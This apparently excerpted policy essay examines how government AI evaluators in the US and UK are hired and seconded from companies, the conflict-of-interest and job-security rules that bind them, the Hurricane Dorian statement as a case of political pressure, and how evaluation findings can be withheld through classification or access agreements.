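Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why the government was replacing its own technologists with borrowed staff who "may still be beholden to an outside employer". The administration had pushed out more than 20,000 technologists the year before, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Brown argued that if the government wanted these particular people, they could leave their companies first. That would remove one conflict of interest, but some engineers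 would then refuse to come.

### The American routes

A federal agency can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, mostly from universities, state and local governments, tribal governments and federally funded research centres. Some other organisations qualify, but they must supply a tax authority letter confirming that they are nonprofit, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. A commercial AI developer therefore cannot lend the US centre an engineer this way.

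A university can lend a researcher to the centre, and she may have ties to companies. OPM allows agencies to count income from certain private consulting as part of an academic's normal pay when calculating the cost of the loan. A professor who consults for a developer might therefore come to the centre as a university employee, although federal conflict-of-interest laws would still apply to her.

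The agency and the university negotiate who pays. Their written agreement covers supervision and should also guarantee that she can return to her old job or one like it. The loan lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. Either side can end it at any time, with 30 days' notice "where possible", and it must end at once if she loses her job at the university. Either organisation can therefore remove her, and she may not know which of them is unhappy with her work.

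The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, accepts company staff. Its partners include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) sets out how the scheme works in NIST's parent department. A company can nominate an employee, but the department appoints, pays and appraises her, and sets her objectives. The term is two years, and the department can extend it to four. It can also end the appointment early for misconduct, poor performance or "administrative reasons", if it follows the usual law for such posts.

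| Route | Who pays | Who appraises | Who can end it | Old job kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan from a university | The agency, the university or both | Depends on the agreement | Either one, at any time | Yes |
| Tech Force fellow on leave from a company | The agency | The agency | The agency | Yes |
| Former company employee with a government post | The agency | The agency | The agency, subject to any appeal rights | No |

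About 500 Tech Force engineers were working for agencies by late 2026, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. No report places any of them at the US centre. The Institute for Law & AI judged in *US Tech Force* that the scheme focused more on modernising old computer systems than on testing frontier models, but that testing would fit it well. The Commerce rules let the head of each bureau set fellows' work, so the head of NIST could presumably assign a fellow to the centre.

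Under some less common arrangements, the company pays more of the evaluator's income. In 1986 government lawyers considered a scheme in which companies would nominate employees and pay them for a year while they worked as "special government employees", a category with an exception to the usual ban on outside pay. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a legal opinion on the Tech Force, cites that scheme as a precedent. An evaluator working on those terms would get all her income from the company.

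The intelligence agencies have had their own staff exchange with the private sector since 2019. *Trading Places Appendix 1* (2021), a survey of such schemes by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, lists terms of three months to two years, with a possible one-year extension. The agencies may reimburse small businesses for the salaries of staff on loan, which suggests that larger companies pay those salaries themselves. The exchange could become relevant to classified cyber evaluations, though nobody has reported an evaluator using it.

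### Keeping company shares

Technology companies pay many of their engineers partly in restricted stock units, shares that the employee receives in instalments (they "vest") as long as she stays with the company. Until March 2026 it was unclear whether an engineer who joined the Tech Force on unpaid leave could keep receiving these shares, because section 209 of the federal criminal code forbids officials to receive outside pay for their government work. Both the payer and the recipient can go to prison for violating it.

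The Justice Department concluded that shares a company had awarded earlier could generally keep vesting, because they rewarded past work. Its lawyers looked for an intentional, direct link between the payment and the government job. They considered how closely the company dealt with the agency, whether the employee could influence the agency on the company's behalf, and the company's stated purpose and apparent motive. They also considered whether people outside government received similar benefits and whether the company would have made the payments anyway.

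In the lawyers' example, a company awards the shares in December 2024, and they vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years. The employee goes into government for twelve months in January 2026. Suppose the award is worth $900,000. She would receive four of the twelve instalments, or $300,000, during her year in government, and another $300,000 would vest after she returned to the company.

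Those payments depend only on her remaining the company's employee. Her employer could not cut an instalment because she had written a harsh report, but it could stop all of them by dismissing her. She would know this, so the company might not need to threaten it. The lawyers advised companies to make any discretionary awards before they nominate anyone, so that the shares do not look like payment for going into government. That guards against a reward in advance, but the company could still reward her after she returned.

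The opinion also makes assumptions that fit an engineer repairing a benefits website better than one testing a frontier model. It assumes that the fellow works on separate technical projects, makes no policy and stays out of anything affecting her company. It also assumes that the company is large and publicly traded, with many kinds of customer. It excludes start-ups because their pay practices vary too much, so a privately held developer would need advice on its own facts.

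The lawyers also suggested that a company with an unusually strong relationship with one agency might prefer not to lend it staff, although they did not think the law required this. OpenAI works closely with the US centre, so an OpenAI engineer on loan there would be a good example of the arrangement they had doubts about.

Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that he would have refused to let anyone with AI stock advise the government on AI. "In the Bush administration, this would have been a no-go," he said. Kupor argued that asking people to forfeit such shares would be unworkable, and that shares earned in earlier years are not payment for government service. Kupor may well be right about the statute, but Painter was worried that the shares' future value depends on how well the company does, whatever they were granted for.

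### When an evaluator has to step aside

A separate law, section 208, bars federal employees from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests or those of their employer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Financial Conflicts of Interests and Impartiality* explains to staff that the ban also covers matters affecting the financial interests of anyone with whom they are negotiating for a job. An employee can sometimes avoid stepping aside by selling the shares that create the conflict or getting a waiver from the agency. Selling shares would not be enough for a fellow on leave from an AI company, because the company would still employ her.

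She therefore could not normally test her own company's model. The rule is sensible, but it is a serious drawback for an evaluation body, which would have borrowed her largely for her knowledge of that company's systems.

It is less clear whether she could test a rival's model. The Commerce rules forbid fellows from working on anything that would "directly and predictably" affect their outside employer's finances. If only three or four companies sell comparable models, a government report that one model is dangerous might send customers to the other companies. An ethics lawyer who thought this effect predictable enough to fall under the rule would have to bar her from working on any leading model, and the agency would then have little reason to borrow her.

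If the lawyer let her test the rival's model, she would learn information that is very valuable to her employer. Federal law forbids officials to disclose confidential information, but she would still know it when she returned to the company. At least one earlier exchange scheme barred company staff from seeing non-public information of business value, according to Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places Appendix 2* (2021). An evaluator could not work under that rule, because an unreleased model is itself that kind of information. The rival could also refuse to give its model to a team that included a competitor's engineer.

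Hiring someone who has left the company is easier. The Department of Energy's *Ethics for Hiring Managers* tells managers to look at the positions an applicant held in the previous year, since they may require temporary recusal from some duties. A former OpenAI researcher who had sold her shares could expect to work on OpenAI's models once any recusal ended. The guidance also warns managers about applicants who say they intend to return to a former employer, because the rules on job negotiations may then apply.

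British practice relies more on individual arrangements. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs UK AISI, agreed measures to deal with some of his financial interests with the department's most senior official. The government has said its usual propriety and ethics rules apply to all secondees. But unless a secondee's agreement is published, outsiders cannot tell what she must sell or which models she may not test.

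### The next job

The recusal rules apply to negotiations and firm arrangements, but an evaluator who only hopes that a developer will hire her one day has nothing to declare. *Seeking Employment in the Private Sector*, the U.S. Department of Agriculture's guidance for its staff, says that federal ethics law "does not prohibit or even discourage" officials from looking for private jobs.

The Tech Force openly encourages recruits to hope for private-sector jobs after their terms. According to MeriTalk, Kupor promised them that after two years Mark Zuckerberg "and all these other guys" would be "clamoring for you". OPM announced that partner companies have agreed to help create paths into the private sector for people who finish their terms. This helps recruitment, but it also gives engineers a reason to keep possible future employers in mind while they work for the government.

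An evaluator who hopes to work for an AI company could test its models more thoroughly but be more cautious when she summarizes her findings. A developer hiring people to attack its own models wants someone who finds what others miss, so a reputation for missing things would not help her. She could show her skill by breaking a safeguard and telling the company privately how she did it. But if she told a minister that the model should not go on sale next week, the company would lose money and might hold it against her.

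UK AISI's record fits the first half of that prediction. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that the US centre found. Two of UK AISI's most senior technical leaders used to work for OpenAI, but the institute still found faults in OpenAI's product. The US centre also employs a prominent former OpenAI researcher, so company ties do not explain the difference between the two bodies, though UK AISI does have far more money and staff.

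But developers usually want to hear about faults like these, and the companies themselves decided to publish them. They are weak evidence of how an evaluator who is thinking about her next job would report a finding that could delay a release. The pollution auditors of Gujarat are a loose comparison, because their incentives at the time mattered as well as their histories. By that reasoning, a secondee whose shares are still vesting is a greater worry than a researcher who left the same company three years ago and sold all her shares.

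Evaluators can also lose their posts because of where they used to work rather than what they found, as reportedly happened to Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic. Selling their shares would not protect them from that. An evaluator whose old company has fallen out with the president might keep quiet for a while, even about a competitor.

### The test case for a company secondee

Suppose a Tech Force fellow at the US centre is on unpaid leave from a developer. She ran the novices' study on a rival's model after an ethics lawyer cleared her to do so. She writes that the model gives substantial help, and two weeks before the release her superior asks for the three edits.

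She can refuse without risking her livelihood. The department might end her appointment, and she would probably not have served long enough to appeal, but she could return to her old job and would still have her shares. However, others can easily dismiss her objection. Her superior can point out that she works for a competitor, and the rival will certainly do so if the report becomes public. Even if she is completely right about the 40 points, she may be the person in the department least able to defend them. The obvious remedy is to give the data to a colleague with no company ties and ask him to write the summary.

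Her interests are also less simple than her superior supposes. Her employer may be about to release a model that would do just as well in the same study. If the centre calls 40 points "substantial" this month, it will be hard to call the same result for her employer's model "some" next month. Her managers would probably prefer the softer word, and she can work this out without hearing from them. She might therefore accept the edits for her employer's sake while appearing to be generous to a competitor.

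If a researcher on loan from a university refused, the centre could end the loan. The university could also end it if it hoped for a grant from the developer. The 30 days' notice would keep her at the centre past the release date, but it applies only "where possible", and her superior could give the summary to someone else in the meantime. She would still have her university post, unless the university itself objected to her refusal.

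Suppose the model belongs to the fellow's own employer. She should have no part in the study. The company objects that no customer will ever have the version without safeguards, so the testers need to know how easily someone could remove the safeguards. She helped build them and could probably answer in five minutes, but the law requires her to stay out of the study. A former employee who had sold her shares and completed her temporary recusal could answer, if the centre had hired one.

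## Does job security make government experts more candid?

Job security probably helps a little, although the main studies measured related behaviour rather than candid reporting. In one experiment, public employees thought tenured colleagues were somewhat better able to refuse a political request. In private firms, workers reported more dangers when losing their job would cost them less. The evidence that hiring matters is firmer. Officials whom politicians did not choose tend to do better on measures of integrity. But experts can also give in to pressure for reasons that have little to do with their own jobs, as the head of the US weather agency did in 2019.

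### What the claim requires

The claim is that protection against dismissal lowers the expected cost of an unwelcome report, so experts make more of them. Imagine a tester deciding whether to send the 40-point result to her superiors without softening it. Roughly speaking, she will do so if

q × B > p × L + S

B is the value to her of someone acting on the full finding, and q is the chance that her report leads to this. p is the chance that her superiors dismiss her for the report, and L is how much she would lose if they did. S covers anything else they might do, such as giving the next good project to someone else.

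Employment protection makes an evaluator less likely to be dismissed for a candid report. Suppose it cuts her chance of dismissal from 20% to 5%, and dismissal would cost her $200,000 in lost pay and seniority. Her expected loss from dismissal falls from $40,000 to $10,000. If she also expects to lose $50,000 worth of promotions and interesting work, which employment protection doesn't prevent, her total expected loss falls only from $90,000 to $60,000. That may be enough to persuade her to write candidly, but if she thinks nobody will act on the report whatever she writes, she has little reason to argue over its wording, however secure her job is.

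The claim that job security makes government experts more candid depends on fear of dismissal being a large part of what keeps them quiet. Experts also have to believe that somebody will enforce their rights and that a candid report might matter. Their superiors then have to pass the report on. Even if all this is true, job security protects testers who exaggerate every danger as well as those who are right, so some of the additional unwelcome reports could be wrong.

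### An experiment with Dominican officials

Job security is hard to separate from the other differences between permanent and temporary officials. Oliveros and Schuster, in *Merit, Tenure, and Bureaucratic Behavior*, tried to do this with an online survey of 558 career public servants in the Dominican Republic between November 2015 and January 2016. They showed each person five pairs of imaginary colleagues and asked questions such as which of the two would be easier to persuade to attend a campaign event. They randomly varied how each colleague had got the job, whether they had tenure, and their education, sex, rank and year of appointment.

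Tenured officials might differ from others in skill or connections, so some of the profiles described people who were still waiting for their tenure paperwork, which could take up to a year. These people resembled their tenured colleagues but did not yet have their protection. The difference between the last two columns of the table is therefore the best estimate of the effect of tenure itself.

| Question about the colleague | Hired by exam, compared with appointment | Tenured, compared with no tenure | Awaiting tenure, compared with no tenure |
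|---|---|---|---|
| Would you trust them to manage project funds transparently? | +10 points | +16 points | +5 points |
| Would they be easier to persuade to attend a campaign event? | −12 points | −8 points | −3 points |
| Would they be easier to motivate to work extra hours? | +7 points | +6 points | +7 points |

The campaign question comes closest to an evaluator's situation because it concerns a political request outside an official's job. Such requests are common in the Dominican Republic, where 38% of public employees admit to working in election campaigns. Tenure made the imaginary colleagues about five points harder to persuade. This effect is small and uncertain, since a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if tenure had no effect.

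The respondents disagreed about whether tenure protected anyone, because governing parties appoint people to the courts and audit bodies that are supposed to enforce it. Among the half who thought it did, tenured colleagues were 11 points harder to persuade, while the other half saw no clear difference. The contrast between the two halves is also weak statistically, but it makes sense that a right does little for people who doubt it will be enforced. An American tester might similarly doubt that the appeal board would stand up to the president.

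The researchers' checks did not support job security as the explanation for the larger gap on managing money. Respondents who doubted that tenure gave any security rated tenured colleagues about as favourably as those who believed it did, so something else may explain the rating. Tenure also had no reliable effect on willingness to work hard. Oliveros and Schuster cite earlier research that links tenure to lower productivity in some academic settings but to higher motivation in the civil services of several rich countries.

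About 28% of the people invited to take part in the study responded, and all were already career officials. They judged imaginary colleagues, so the study measured reputations, not behaviour. Unlike most studies, though, it tested tenure and hiring separately, and hiring by exam had more dependable effects than tenure.

### Who does the hiring

Comparisons between countries also support hiring on merit. In *The Merit of Meritocratization*, Dahlström, Lapuente and Teorell studied 52 countries and found less corruption where governments recruited on merit, even after allowing for many other explanations. According to Oliveros and Schuster, neither this study nor an earlier comparison by Rauch and Evans found a significant link between corruption and job stability. These studies cannot rule out that low corruption leads to merit hiring, since a fairly honest government will find merit hiring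 easier to introduce.

Tenure may do better on other measures. *Bureaucratic Structure, Regulatory Quality, and Entrepreneurship in a Comparative Perspective* examined merit hiring and tenure in a global sample, and found better regulation where individual politicians cannot easily control the bureaucracy. But a country can regulate well for many reasons other than its scientists' candour.

Oliveros and Schuster cite two American studies, Lewis (2007) and Gallo and Lewis (2012), that compared political appointees with career officials and linked appointees to lower performance. Appointees can usually expect to lose their jobs when the government changes, but they also tend to differ from career officials in their experience and their reasons for taking the job. It is therefore hard to know how much of the gap comes from job security.

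The most relevant survey of candour is Cooper's (2018) *Encouraging civil servants to be frank and fearless*, which used data on federal civil servants in Canada. The more they believed that the government hired on merit, the less they feared reprisals for disagreeing with their superiors. The link held after Cooper controlled for several other influences. However, the survey measured perceptions of hiring and reprisals, and having a good manager may make someone more positive about both. The study also examined hiring rather than protection from dismissal.

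Merit hiring may work mainly by taking the choice away from politicians. *Bureaucratic Selection and Weberian Values* (2026) reports that, on tasks measuring Indonesian officials' commitment to values such as neutrality, officials selected on merit did no better than those selected by lottery, and both groups did better than patronage hires. The result suggests that an evaluation body could hire specialists without a formal exam and keep much of the benefit, provided that ministers do not choose them. For example, a biologist selected by other biologists would owe the minister much less than a party supporter would.

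Promotion matters too. An evaluator who cannot be dismissed may still want to be promoted, and a superior who wants a softer report may influence that decision. In *Careers, Connections, and Corruption Risks*, Charron et al. (2016) found that corruption risks in public procurement were lower in European regions where careers depended more on merit.

### When losing a job costs less

The best causal evidence that fear of losing a job keeps people quiet comes from private firms. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which reduce the loss from being dismissed (L) without changing the probability of dismissal (p).

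After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were probably justified. The effects were concentrated in firms whose weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring suggested a higher risk of retaliation. That is what one would expect if some employees had already known about dangers but kept quiet because they could not afford to lose their jobs.

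It is less certain that an evaluator would respond the same way. An inspector can go and see whether a guardrail is missing, whereas a tester who objects to the word "some" is asking people to share her judgement of an uncertain result. The workers also went to an outside regulator that could punish the firm, so they had more reason to think a complaint would achieve something.

### Asking staff

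A survey asking evaluators whether a superior has ever softened their findings would be hard to interpret, because many might not reply. Suppose a body has 100 evaluators and 28 reply, about the same response rate as in the Dominican study, and 14 of them say a superior has softened a finding. That is half of those who replied, but the true share of all evaluators could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the others had experienced it, to 86%, if all of them had. People with a grievance may be keener to answer, while those who are most afraid may not trust a promise of anonymity.

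Interviews have the same problem on a smaller scale. Bogardus and Northey (2026) interviewed 11 anonymous federal employees for *Trump rattles federal workforce with latest order*, after President Trump moved the first posts into the at-will Schedule Policy/Career. One, at the Environmental Protection Agency, said of the affected managers, "Basically, they won't push back." But the employee also thought these managers had already served at the administration's discretion. If so, they may not have pushed back much before the order either. A senior administration official replied that competent, professional staff had "nothing to be afraid of". Neither remark is evidence of how managers have behaved since the order.

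### The Hurricane Dorian statement

The Commerce Department houses both the US centre and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Weather Service. On 1 September 2019, Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit "(much) harder than anticipated" by Hurricane Dorian. Twenty minutes later, the weather service's Birmingham office tweeted that Alabama would "NOT see any impacts".

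The three forecasters on duty testified that they had not seen Trump's tweet when they issued what looked like a deliberate contradiction of him. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) found no evidence against their account. Members of the public had been phoning the office to ask about the storm, and four of the calls came before Trump's tweet. Alabama had stopped its emergency briefings the day before because the forecast track had shifted away from the state.

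By 2 September the weather service had explained all this to NOAA's leaders, but Trump kept returning to the subject. He sent 11 tweets about Alabama in less than a week, and on 4 September he displayed a NOAA map that somebody had altered with a marker pen. The next day Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, asked Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross for "a correction or an explanation or both". Ross suggested that the Birmingham office might have been answering questions from the public, but Mulvaney was apparently not satisfied.

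On 6 September officials met at the department's headquarters to draft a public statement. Ross and his chief of staff, Michael Walsh, joined by phone while travelling from Greece to Turkey. Several participants recalled that David Dewhirst, a department official, did most of the drafting in a notes app on his iPad. He kept no earlier versions.

Neil Jacobs, the atmospheric scientist who was NOAA's acting head, recalled a first draft that was "just ripping" the Birmingham office. He, NOAA communications director Julie Roberts and two career communications employees said they had objected to criticising the office by name. Ross, Walsh, Dewhirst and two other department officials recalled no such objection. Without the drafts, the inspector general could not determine which account was right.

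Roberts refused to sign the statement, and NOAA released it unsigned that afternoon. In it, NOAA complained that the Birmingham tweet "spoke in absolute terms that were inconsistent with probabilities" in the best forecasts.

Jacobs thought this was technically correct. An official map had given a small part of Alabama a 5–10% chance of tropical-storm-force winds, so "any impacts" was too strong. But the Birmingham office usually doesn't issue even a watch until the probability reaches about 30–40%, and its forecasters knew that the chance was falling. Jacobs called the objection "splitting hairs over a technicality". Each of the three edits to the novices' study would similarly leave a true sentence that misled readers.

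### Did anyone threaten to fire them?

Newspapers reported that Ross had threatened people's jobs, but the inspector general found no credible evidence that he or anyone else had done so directly. The only evidence against Ross was a set of notes by NOAA's chief of staff, who later doubted that he had understood the story correctly. Ross called the idea that work on a press release could threaten a job "silly".

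Jacobs agreed that nobody had told him he would be fired, but he "definitely felt like our jobs were on the line" and pointed out that the president could fire him for no reason. Roberts recalled Walsh telling her that jobs could be at risk, which Walsh denied. The inspector general concluded that it was reasonable for Jacobs to infer a threat because the demand had come from the White House.

More job security might have made Jacobs braver, but he also gave way because he believed that the department would get its statement whatever he did, and that the statement would be worse without him. In the formula, he put q close to zero. He thought he could resign, refuse and probably be fired, or stay and soften the wording. He had run a research division in the private sector, so he could presumably have found other work. He told investigators that he would make the same choice again.

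The career communications employees had more job protection than Jacobs and Roberts, who were political appointees. All four said they objected. But the career staff still formatted the statement and sent it out, and one of them later described feeling ashamed of the agency for the first time. Their greater security may have made it easier to object, but it did not lead them to refuse. With so few people involved, the case cannot show what they would have done without that protection.

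Some people at the weather service were bolder once the statement was out. Its leaders sent all staff a message defending the integrity of the forecasts, without asking NOAA or the department for approval. Two days later the service's director praised the Birmingham forecasters at a conference in Alabama, and the audience gave them a standing ovation. Jacobs told the conference the next day that nobody's job was under threat.

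One Birmingham forecaster was upset enough to ask for other duties for a short time, and another employee described feeling that they had done the job properly and might be in trouble for it. The inspector general warned that the rebuke could make forecasters more reluctant to issue safety messages. Nobody seems to have measured whether it did, but the Birmingham forecasters stood by their tweet.

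### The inquiries and their aftermath

Two inquiries followed. The inspector general found that the forecasters had acted properly and that the department had required a statement that did not serve NOAA's interests. Government Executive's *IG* (2020) reported that she then accused the department of delaying and thwarting the release of her full report, and that the department denied the accusation.

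NOAA also commissioned an outside panel to investigate four complaints under its scientific integrity policy, which forbids political interference in the agency's science. One complaint came from Craig McLean, NOAA's acting chief scientist. Volz (2020), in *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, accepted the panel's conclusion that Jacobs and Roberts had broken the policy, partly because they had not consulted the Birmingham office. The panel cleared NOAA's leaders over their instructions to staff on dealing with the media.

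The policy covered only NOAA's own people, so it applied to the two officials who said they had tried to remove the criticism of Birmingham but not to the Commerce officials who, they said, had insisted on it. Volz, a senior NOAA official, acknowledged that Jacobs and Roberts had been under "significant external pressure", and recommended that the department adopt its own integrity policy. An evaluator at the US centre could face the same problem if NIST's rules bound her managers but the pressure came from Commerce or the White House.

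VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the panel recommended no punishments. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Jacobs denied violating the policy, while McLean regretted that no punishment followed. By then Roberts had moved to another part of the Commerce Department, and Trump had nominated Jacobs to lead NOAA permanently.

In July 2025, NOAA put Volz and its deputy general counsel, Jeff Dillen, on administrative leave. Both men had led the integrity investigation, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. A Senate committee was due to consider Jacobs's new nomination to lead the agency less than a week later (Johansen and Cusick, *NOAA places 2 veteran officials on leave*, 2025). A former NOAA official told CNN that the timing was "an interesting coincidence".

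A NOAA spokeswoman said the two men were on leave for unrelated reasons, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Commerce Clears NOAA Nominations*. Volz told Cusick (2025) that he had no idea what the investigation into his performance was about (*NOAA satellite chief still doesn’t know why he’s on leave*). The timing alone does not prove retaliation. But other officials will have noticed it, and someone deciding whether to sign an awkward finding today may worry about who will run the agency in five years.

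NOAA's chief of staff post has since lost its protection as well. Trump reclassified it in June 2026, according to McKenzie (2026) in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*. The person who held the post in 2019 was among those who argued against the Dorian statement.

### Evaluators with other job offers

These studies measured corruption, campaigning, safety complaints and fear of reprisal, but not whether experts softened their reports. It is reasonable to expect job protection to affect AI evaluators in the same direction, but the size of the effect could be very different because many of them could quickly find another well-paid job.

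If protection again cuts the chance of dismissal from 20% to 5%, it is worth $30,000 to a scientist who would lose $200,000 if dismissed, but only $3,000 to an engineer who would find a new job within a month and lose $20,000. The engineer may be more candid than the scientist because he has less to fear, but protection adds little to his candour. The Dominican results offer some support for this idea. Respondents thought better-educated colleagues were harder to recruit for campaign events, and Oliveros and Schuster suggest this may be because those colleagues have better prospects in the private sector.

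A strong job market also makes it easier to leave. An engineer who loses an argument about the summary can resign rather than spend months fighting over it, leaving the next draft to someone who may be more compliant. Protection against dismissal would not stop the engineer from leaving, but it might make a colleague who wants to stay more willing to keep arguing.

The engineer's calculation changes if his finding would annoy his future employers. A report that embarrasses only a minister should not hurt his prospects at an AI company, and one that embarrasses a single developer might even help him with its rivals. But suppose he finds that every leading model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and he recommends delaying all of them. If the whole industry then became reluctant to hire him, losing his government job might cost him $200,000 after all, and a permanent post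 would be worth ten times as much to him as before.

Not everyone who handles a finding could get another job as easily as an engineer. A policy adviser who summarises the report in two lines for the Commerce Secretary may have spent her whole career in government and have few offers from AI companies. Job protection would probably increase her candour more than the engineer's, but several posts like hers at NIST are now at-will.

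## How can findings be held back without anyone losing a job?

Even if nobody can dismiss the tester who ran the novices' study, and her superiors don't change her statement that the model gives "substantial" help, the public may never hear about the 40-point result. An official can classify it or decline to publish it, and the company can invoke a confidentiality term. The study might not have taken place at all if the company had supplied its model too late or the evaluation body had run out of money. Nobody has punished the tester in any of these cases, so employment protection gives her nothing to appeal against.

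### Who decides whether to publish

UK AISI and the US centre both belong to government departments, so the people who run a test do not have the final say on whether its results are published. British ministers can also decline to reveal that a test took place. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. The minister for AI replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it can test, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aimed to publish results "where possible" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

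Six months later Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI had early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). If he could safely name three companies in July, habit may have been as much a reason for the January refusal as security.

The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to another answer from Narayan. It has published reports on some of them by name and has also described trends across many models at once, so outsiders cannot work out what share of its findings became public. When it published its first results in May 2024, on models already available to the public, it mentioned that it had also tested a model before release but gave no results for it.

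Even inside the AI Security Institute, few people may know about a withheld finding. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's 2024 account of its methods, describes dividing staff into groups with lists of named members and giving code names to each main company and each pre-release test. These measures protect trade secrets, but they also mean that fewer colleagues would notice if a report never appeared.

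### What Executive Order 14409 changes

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They were also to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for sharing them with the public.

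It is unclear who decides what is appropriate. The order's next sentence gives the NSA's director the power to make "such a determination". Budd, the Republican senator who objected to the June halt, took this to mean deciding when to share an assessment. Hickok (2026), who runs research at an AI policy group, took it to mean deciding whether a model crosses the threshold, in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Hickok's reading is probably better, since the order's previous sentence uses "determine" for the threshold and not for sharing. On that reading, the order doesn't name anyone to decide on sharing, and the agencies running the process would presumably settle it among themselves.

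NIST has a weak position on either reading. The agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the process, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult either official before making the determination.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not by itself classify the novices' study, which concerns biology. It also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model, subject to "nondisclosure requirements", for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a researcher who wanted to see an assessment could not sue under it.

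### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. Hickok, although critical of the order, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential because someone who knew them could manipulate the results. A developer might refuse to hand over an unreleased model if it expected the model's weaknesses to be made public before it had fixed them.

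These reasons apply more strongly to methods than to conclusions. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* publicly described in general terms what Anthropic's model could do. The model was the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to a network. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders. It also advised organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems.

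An attacker would learn little from that report about breaking into systems. Britain presumably has many of the same adversaries as the United States, so its decision to publish weakens the argument that every such conclusion must stay secret. The American benchmark might still need more protection if it used software flaws that nobody else had found, since even a score could then reveal something.

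Publishing a conclusion also lets people outside government act on it. Budd argued that public reports help businesses avoid unsafe models and give other researchers results they can use in their own work. Hickok compared AI testing with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria or keeps records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. She objected that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. An executive order cannot remove Congress's power to demand documents, but members need to know an assessment exists before they can ask for it.

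### What the access agreements disclose

The British government has published memoranda with three of the companies whose models UK AISI tests. The first was DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from December, contains the clearest promise of access.

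The US centre announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The centre has since renegotiated them. NIST's May 2026 announcement described the purpose of the expanded agreements but not their terms on publishing findings.

| Agreement | What the evaluators get | Legally binding? | Terms on publishing results |
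|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks | No | None |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | No | None |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models, under a memorandum lasting 36 months | No | None |
| US centre and five companies, as announced by May 2026 | Tests before and after release, including in classified settings | Not stated | Not stated |

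The important terms may be in other documents. Each British memorandum is "without prejudice" to any binding agreements, so a separate contract could contain stricter confidentiality rules, although the phrase is standard and doesn't prove that such a contract exists. The public doesn't know how long a company has to comment on a draft, whether it can remove a passage, or who decides when the company and the evaluators disagree about what counts as a trade secret.

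The American announcement may also leave out publication because the agreements do not provide for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about tests. NIST said the newer ones would support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding "in government" of AI. A company could meet all three aims without any results being made public.

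The British memoranda also cover much more than testing. In the document that promises access for UK AISI, Google DeepMind and the government also discuss a version of the company's Gemini model for schools. The two sides agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm the company in bidding for government contracts. The document contains no similar assurance that a harsh test result would leave the rest of the partnership unaffected.

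### What a company can do before the report is finished

A company can legitimately ask to see a finding early. UK AISI reports to developers before release so they can correct weaknesses, and the testers need to talk to the company's engineers to understand the model. The company can also use those conversations to argue for a milder report. In its 2024 account, UK AISI described a partial defence. Before it receives a model, it writes down its methods and drafts the report, including the kinds of headline statement it expects to make.

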